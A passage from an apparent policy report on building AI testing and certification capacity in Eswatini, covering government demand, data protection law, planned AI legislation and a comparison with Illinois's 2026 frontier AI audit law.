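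The government is a more promising customer. Digital Watch's *Eswatini advances digital vision with new laws, 5G and skills training* (2025) reported that the information and communications ministry had launched more than 11 digital public services and planned 90 more within three years. Not all of them will use AI, but the ministry's plans for Mbabane include AI-enabled surveillance. Cameras that misidentify people could do serious harm, and a management certificate would not show how often they make that mistake. The laboratory would be more useful there, provided the government let it publish the results.

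The Eswatini Revenue Service has signed an agreement with the University of Eswatini, whose AI Academy will train the revenue service's staff in AI, according to Eswatini Financial Times' *ERS staff to receive AI training under new UNESWA deal*. The academy is an obvious partner for the centre's courses. If the revenue service later uses AI to select people for investigation, it will face the same questions about errors and appeals that Ghana's customs service faced at Tema.

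The Auditor-General, Timothy Matsebula, could also create demand. ITWeb's *Eswatini audit office integrates AI in new strategy* reports that the office's plan for 2026 to 2030 brings digital tools into public auditing, and that Matsebula urged more than 80 audit officers to adopt them. By law, the office audits all public money collected and spent, so its auditors could start asking ministries what evidence they had, before paying for an AI system, that it worked. The plan also aims to strengthen the office's legal independence.

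*Eswatini Risks Missing a US$75M AI Payoff* (Ncube, 2026) reports on a study that ranked Eswatini 52nd of 56 Commonwealth countries for the AI readiness of its young people, with a ten-year gain of $75 million at risk. The ranking suggests that the centre may struggle to recruit, but a country with few young programmers can still need someone to check the AI it imports.

### What the law requires

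Eswatini has had a Data Protection Act since 2022. UNDP's 2024 assessment found notable progress on data protection and cybersecurity rules but inconsistent enforcement. A certificate cannot make up for this, because it does not give anyone the power to fine a lender.

No law in Eswatini currently appears to require an organisation to have its AI certified or tested, but more rules are planned. In 2025, the information and communications minister, Savannah Maziya, announced plans for legislation on AI, robotics and satellites. In April 2026, officials and other interested groups met in Mbabane to work on a national data policy, with support from the EU and GIZ. The same project is to create a way for whistleblowers to report misuse of data, which could reveal problems that a scheduled audit would miss.

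A July 2026 Illinois law is the first state law in the US to require large developers of the most advanced AI to have independent audits every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers covered by the law cannot decline such an audit, whereas a bank in Mbabane can.

Eswatini has no developers of the kind the Illinois law covers, so copying the law as it stands would not be useful. A version suited to Eswatini would apply to organisations that use AI to make important decisions about people, such as lenders and government departments. It would also need a realistic starting date. Illinois left about a year and a half between signing its law and the first year of audits. If Eswatini imposed a similar duty before the Authority had qualified auditors, its banks would have to hire auditors from abroad, as its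 factories did for ISO 9001 until 2022.
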